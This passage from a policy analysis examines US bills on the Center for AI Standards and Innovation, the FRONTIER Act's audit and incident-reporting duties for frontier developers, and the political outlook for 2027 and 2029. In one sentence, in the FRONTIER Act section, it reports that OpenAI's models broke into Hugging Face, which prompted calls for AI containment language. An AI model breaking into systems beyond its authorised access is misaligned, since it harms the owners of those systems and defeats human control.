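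The bills differ on whether they require work with foreign partners. H.R. 9363 permits the director to collaborate with similar institutes abroad, except those in China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. That would explicitly authorise exchanges with Britain, but an administration could stop them without breaking the law. The Senate bill and the Great American draft require work with allies, in nearly the same words. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft incorporated text from the Senate bill. Both the bill and the draft list shared test environments and joint "red-teaming", in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. Neither sets a minimum amount of work, so a couple of meetings a year might meet the requirement.

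The draft would also direct the Energy Department and NIST to form coalitions with like-minded governments on technical standards. It would exclude China unless the US Trade Representative certifies that China complies with World Trade Organization rules. The coalitions would promote American standards and share good practice on cybersecurity, but would not give partners a right to test American models.

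One clause in the Senate bill could make cooperation harder. It allows only the company and CAISI to see a company's confidential material, and lets the company decide what is confidential. Read literally, the clause would stop CAISI from showing such material to British testers, or to specialists at the National Security Agency, unless the company agreed to treat it as non-confidential. H.R. 9363 is less restrictive. It bars CAISI from publishing a developer's information without consent and governments in the United States from using it for regulation, but it doesn't limit the material to one office.

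H.R. 9363 permits but does not require the director to release evaluations, so the pause in public reports that officials ordered in 2026 would have been lawful under it. Lieu's bill offers more protection against political interference, because it requires CAISI to follow scientific-integrity policies and to let staff and outsiders report violations anonymously. But under his bill, even the creation of the centre depends on available money.

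H.R. 9363 would give CAISI's director a place in any White House process on AI policy and direct access to the National Security Council. This would be a real gain in status, since Trump's June order on new models didn't name CAISI. But H.R. 9363 and the CAISI sections of the Senate and Lieu bills all deny CAISI any new enforcement authority over developers.

### Binding duties under the FRONTIER Act

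In July 2026 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a separate bill based on one part of their draft, as the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* reported. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would impose duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The main duties would apply if a developer has also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development in the previous three years. The June draft used only a revenue threshold of $500 million a year, so it would have missed a well-funded laboratory with little revenue.

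These developers would have to publish a framework for catastrophic risks, follow it, and pay for an independent audit every year. They would report critical incidents to the government within 72 hours. Companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would also need a licensed verifier to report at least every six months on whether their precautions were adequate. Violations of the transparency rules could cost $1 million a day.

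The bill treats precautions as "adequate" if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Two administrations could weigh those benefits differently, and so disagree about whether precautions are adequate, even with the same evidence. The bill counts an incident as catastrophic if it kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage.

Much also depends on a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, whom the Commerce Secretary would appoint. The largest developers would not need a verifier until a year after the Under Secretary had licensed the first one with room for clients, so an administration could postpone this requirement, the bill's strictest, indefinitely by continuing to reject applicants. The Under Secretary could also release companies from the rules by raising the thresholds, but could not lower them to cover more companies.

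Other parts would be harder to neglect. The yearly audit requires no licensed verifier, so it would begin a year after enactment under any president. State attorneys general could ask to receive incident reports and could sue developers themselves, but a federal lawsuit over the same violations would put a state's case on hold. Allied governments could read the published audits and frameworks but would not receive the confidential reports.

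*US HB9925* (LegiScan, 2026) lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, one sponsor, Virginia Democrat Suhas Subramanyam, asked for a committee vote in September and new language on containing AI systems.

### Anthropic's draft and Rasser's agency

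Anthropic's leaked draft would have given the government less control. According to The Next Web, evaluators would not have needed a licence, and officials could have blocked a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress. Anthropic said the draft's wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

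The June 2026 export directive provides a good argument for the court requirement. No judge ruled on the directive before the Commerce Secretary withdrew it, and a hearing would have forced the government to produce its evidence. But a danger may be real before anyone can prove it is imminent. A new court procedure would also fail to protect foreign users if the Commerce Department could still use its export powers instead.

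Martijn Rasser proposes a dedicated agency to review frontier models, with mutual recognition among allies. Britain and the United States could then accept each other's test results. Companies would face fewer duplicate tests, and allied institutes would gain a formal role. Of the proposals discussed here, this one would do the most for foreign testers.

Drug regulation offers a useful precedent. American and European regulators began work in 2014 on accepting each other's inspections of drug factories. That work survived the change from Obama to Trump, and the agreement took effect in November 2017. The Americans did not finish assessing the inspectorates of all 28 EU members until July 2019, because each side had to be confident in the other's work.

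AI testing is less ready for mutual recognition than factory inspection is. Inspectors have had decades to agree on what a clean factory looks like, whereas British and American testers ranked o1 differently on similar cyber tasks in 2024. The two governments could start by accepting each other's results on a few tests with fixed settings and keep repeating the others. They would also need a rule on access, since Britain can't test a model it never receives.

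### The defence authorisation bill

A stand-alone AI bill has to compete for time in both houses, so sponsors often try to add their text to the National Defense Authorization Act. The act is one of the few bills Congress must pass every year (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Most successful federal lawmaking on AI since late 2022 has gone through it (Kraus, 2026, *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*). The fiscal 2026 version contained nearly two dozen AI provisions.

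The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released the negotiated text of the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) on 8 December 2026. None of its nine divisions is about AI, although some cover subjects as far from defence as forests and water projects. The research title includes a trial of software to protect data in AI systems, but that is a Pentagon programme. As of 8 December, there was no confirmation that the bill codified CAISI. The headings alone don't rule it out, because a provision could be in the last division, "Other Matters".

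Congress does use this bill to codify government bodies, and the same text would give legal status to a Pentagon science board and a research-security programme. Civilian AI measures have been harder to pass. Mike Johnson, the Republican House speaker, and Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader in the Senate, worked on adding an AI package to must-pass legislation after the 2024 election, but the deal never materialised, according to Axios' *What's inside the FY25 NDAA for tech* (2024). A year later, negotiators left out an override of state AI laws that Trump wanted, after strong resistance in both parties, MeriTalk reported.

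If the fiscal 2027 act doesn't codify CAISI, the four bills will almost certainly lapse when the current Congress ends in early January. Their sponsors would have to reintroduce them, and the committee's unanimous vote for H.R. 9363 would no longer count.

### How much a statute protects

An act of Congress would oblige the Commerce Department to keep a testing body and would authorise money for it. Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year, and it often appropriates less than it authorised. For fiscal 2024, it authorised about $15.6 billion for the National Science Foundation but appropriated about $9.1 billion. CAISI could therefore be established in law and still lack the money to hire staff.

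The administration would have just as much discretion over appointments. H.R. 9363 requires the Commerce Department to appoint a qualified director within three months, but it gives the director no fixed term and no protection from dismissal, so it would not have kept Collin Burns in the job. The Senate would not vote on the appointment, so senators could not block an unsuitable director or insist on a good one.

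In 2025, the Trump administration tested the limits of statutory protection by cutting back or trying to close several agencies that Congress had written into law.

| Agency | Basis in law | What the administration did in 2025 | Court outcome by the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAID | Act of 1998 | Cancelled most programmes and moved the rest to the State Department | Courts required payment for finished work, but the Supreme Court let officials withhold $4 billion |
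| Department of Education | Act of 1979 | Moved to dismiss nearly 1,400 employees | The Supreme Court let the dismissals proceed during the lawsuit |
| US Institute of Peace | Act of 1984 | Removed its leaders and dismissed most of its staff | A judge ruled the takeover unlawful, but an appeals court suspended the ruling |
| Institute of Museum and Library Services | Act of 1996 | Cancelled grants and put most staff on leave | A judge ruled for 21 states, and the agency restored the grants |

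USAID is the clearest example of how a new administration can dismantle an agency that has a basis in statute. President John F. Kennedy set it up by executive order in 1961, and Congress gave it a statutory basis in 1998. Trump froze foreign aid on his first day back in office in January 2025. On 10 March, Secretary of State Marco Rubio said that the administration had cancelled 83% of USAID's programmes. The State Department took over the remaining work on 1 July, although Congress had not repealed the law.

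Aid groups won some of their cases. On 5 March the Supreme Court refused, by five votes to four, to block an order that the government pay for work they had already done. Later that month a judge in Maryland found that the shutdown had probably violated the Constitution, but an appeals court suspended his order within ten days. In September the Supreme Court let the administration withhold $4 billion that Congress had appropriated. The majority thought that the law against withholding funds probably barred the groups' lawsuit, because it gives the power to sue to the head of Congress's audit office. The order was interim, but the money was due to expire four days later.

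The museum and library agency did better because 21 states sued and could point to grants that they and their libraries had lost. A testing body would have few such plaintiffs. CAISI doesn't distribute large grants, its agreements with companies are voluntary, and a foreign institute would struggle to show that American law entitled it to anything. Dismissed employees could sue, but courts often send them to federal personnel boards first.

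A court ruling may also come too late to restore an evaluation programme. The judge in the library case ruled in November 2025, about eight months after Trump's order to shrink the agency. A library can still use a grant that is restored late, but if CAISI's cyber specialists left for better-paid jobs in industry, a court could not bring them back eight months later. Companies would also have released several new models in the meantime.

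Still, a statute would be worth having. CAISI is much less controversial than foreign aid, and the Trump administration has given it more work instead of trying to abolish it. If the law required CAISI to exist, officials who wanted to close it would have to defend that choice in public. H.R. 9363 would also require a yearly report to Congress on CAISI's budget, goals and staff shortages. If one administration neglected CAISI, the next could rebuild it without waiting for a new law.

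So far, political control of CAISI has been a greater danger than its closure. Congress could, for example, set a deadline for publishing a summary of every evaluation, provide funding for several years at a time, or require officials to notify it before they restrict an allied institute's access. It could also exempt named allied testers from export licence requirements. H.R. 9363 and the CAISI sections of the Senate and Lieu bills contain none of these measures, which would probably help allied governments more than codification alone.

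### Divisions within both parties

Democrats won both houses by wide margins in November 2026. In Transformer's assessment, AI decided few votes outside some local races and ballot measures, but the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly and pro-safety groups did well. The new majority is therefore likely to be more interested in AI safety but to lack a single plan for it.

The parties disagree less about testing models than about who should regulate developers. Every member who voted on H.R. 9363 in committee supported it. The committee's Republican chair, Brian Babin, wanted a larger budget for CAISI, and Senator Budd had asked the White House to let it publish again. These Republicans see testing as a way to compete with China and protect national security.

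Republicans are split over how strictly the federal government should regulate AI. Trump and several congressional leaders want a light national standard that overrides state laws. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, championed the ten-year ban on state AI rules that the Senate rejected almost unanimously in 2025. Josh Hawley wants much stricter federal control. In September 2025 he and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced a bill that would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in an Energy Department testing programme before deploying them.

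Democrats are split over what to accept in return for federal safety rules. Trahan, Subramanyam and Scott Peters of California supported the Great American draft along with Republicans Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Erin Houchin. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, DLA Piper reports. The main dispute was over the draft's override of state laws. Peters later said that criticism from researchers and civil society had led to a better bill, the FRONTIER Act, and praised its uniform standards, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act* from Rep. Obernolte's office.

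A single federal rule would also be easier for foreign governments to understand. But if Congress overrode state laws and a later administration failed to enforce the federal law, neither would protect Americans. As a compromise, Congress could let state attorneys general enforce the federal law, as the FRONTIER Act does.

A new House AI safety caucus is also bipartisan, with seven Republicans among its 26 founding members. A caucus can't issue subpoenas or send a bill to the floor, and 26 members are only about 6% of the House. But it can give allies to Republicans who favour safety rules, which may matter when a bill needs support from both parties.

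### January 2027 and January 2029

| | January 2027: Democratic Congress under Trump | January 2029: new president of either party |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Committee chairs, hearings and subpoenas | Executive orders, agency leaders, informal requests to companies and positions at the UN |
| After about a year | A new budget, defence bill and completed investigations | A first full budget, revised federal rules and new staff |
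| Only with Congress and the president | Codification, binding duties on developers and an override of state laws | Repeal or renewal of those laws, or permanent limits on export powers |

Budgets and defence bills also need the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto. They are in the second row because Congress must take them up every year, while it can put off a codification bill indefinitely.

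### What Democrats can do from January 2027

The new majority will control every committee from its first weeks. Cantwell, who co-wrote the Senate bill, is in line to lead the Senate Commerce Committee because she has been its senior Democrat. Committees could call CAISI's acting director to testify, ask why public reports stopped, and demand the White House's unpublished testing framework. They could also ask officials to explain the September request to delay British testing. Even partial answers would give allied governments information they have struggled to get.

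Subpoenas work slowly against a president who resists. House Democrats subpoenaed Trump's former White House counsel Don McGahn in April 2019 but did not hear his testimony until June 2021, after Trump had left office. Committees may get information faster from the AI companies, which know what the government asked of them and have more reason to stay on good terms with Congress.

Spending is a stronger but slower tool. The first budget the new Congress will handle from the beginning is for fiscal 2028, which starts on 1 October 2027. Appropriators could give CAISI more than $10 million, reserve part of it for work with allies and require regular reports. Trump needs spending bills too, so he may accept provisions that he would veto on their own. After 2025, however, Democrats have reason to doubt that his officials would spend all the money.

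New laws will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override his veto. Even a comfortable Democratic majority in the Senate is likely to need Republican votes to reach sixty. Congress has overridden Trump before on a bill that dealt with AI, the defence bill for fiscal 2021, which he had vetoed for reasons unrelated to AI. Both houses had voted to override him by 1 January 2021. The bill contained the National AI Initiative Act, which H.R. 9363 would amend.

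A narrow bill to codify CAISI has the best prospects, since Trump's AI Action Plan relies on the body and Republicans on the House Science Committee backed it. The FRONTIER Act would be harder to pass. Trump prefers voluntary agreements, but he also wants one national standard in place of state laws, which gives both sides something to trade. A deal might split Democrats again. If no deal passes, Democrats could still use hearings and the budget, but neither would stop the Commerce Department from restricting foreign access to another model.

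### What a new president could change in January 2029

The Constitution bars Trump from being elected president a third time, so the November 2028 election should bring a new president even if a Republican wins. On 20 January 2029 that president could revoke Executive Order 14409, replace the Commerce Secretary and tell companies they may immediately share new models with allied testers. The State Department could also support the next UN panel. The only step that would need a vote is the appointment of a permanent Commerce Secretary, whom the Senate would have to confirm.

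A Democratic president would probably let CAISI publish more and would be more likely to support the UN's work. Allied governments would still be unlikely to get unlimited access, because a Democrat would receive the same warnings about models that can break into banks or power grids, and Biden's administration also restricted technology exports and promoted American leadership in AI. Leading Democrats have not always been strict with developers. Governor Newsom, often named as a possible candidate, signed California's frontier AI law in 2025 but had vetoed a tougher bill the year before.

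A Republican president might keep much of Trump's approach, with voluntary tests and early access for American agencies. Vice President Vance's speech in Paris suggests that he would resist foreign rules for American companies. But a Republican closer to Hawley could support compulsory testing, and one closer to Young could work more with allies. A party's choice of nominee could matter to foreign testers nearly as much as which party wins.

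Other changes would take a year or more. The new president's first full budget would cover fiscal 2030, which begins in October 2029. CAISI would need time to recruit, and companies would want to renegotiate their agreements. If the FRONTIER Act had become law, officials would have to publish proposed changes to its rules, take comments and defend the result in court. They could stop enforcing the rules much sooner, though state attorneys general could still sue.

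Rules that an outgoing administration finishes late are easier to remove. Under the Congressional Review Act of 1996, a new Congress can cancel recent rules by simple majority if the president signs the resolution, and the agency can't issue a substantially similar rule without new legislation. Republicans used this power in 2017 and 2025, and Democrats in 2021. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the main rules. If Congress passed it in 2027 and officials met that deadline, the rules would be too old to cancel this way by January 2029. If officials delayed the rules until late 2028, a new majority could cancel them within weeks.

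If Congress wrote CAISI into law, repealing that law would require another act, but a president who opposed it could wait for it to expire. If H.R. 9363 became law in 2027, it would expire in 2032, before the end of the presidential term that begins in 2029. Lieu's version would expire in 2033. The $100 million a year in the Great American draft would end earlier, on 30 September 2029, just over eight months after the inauguration.
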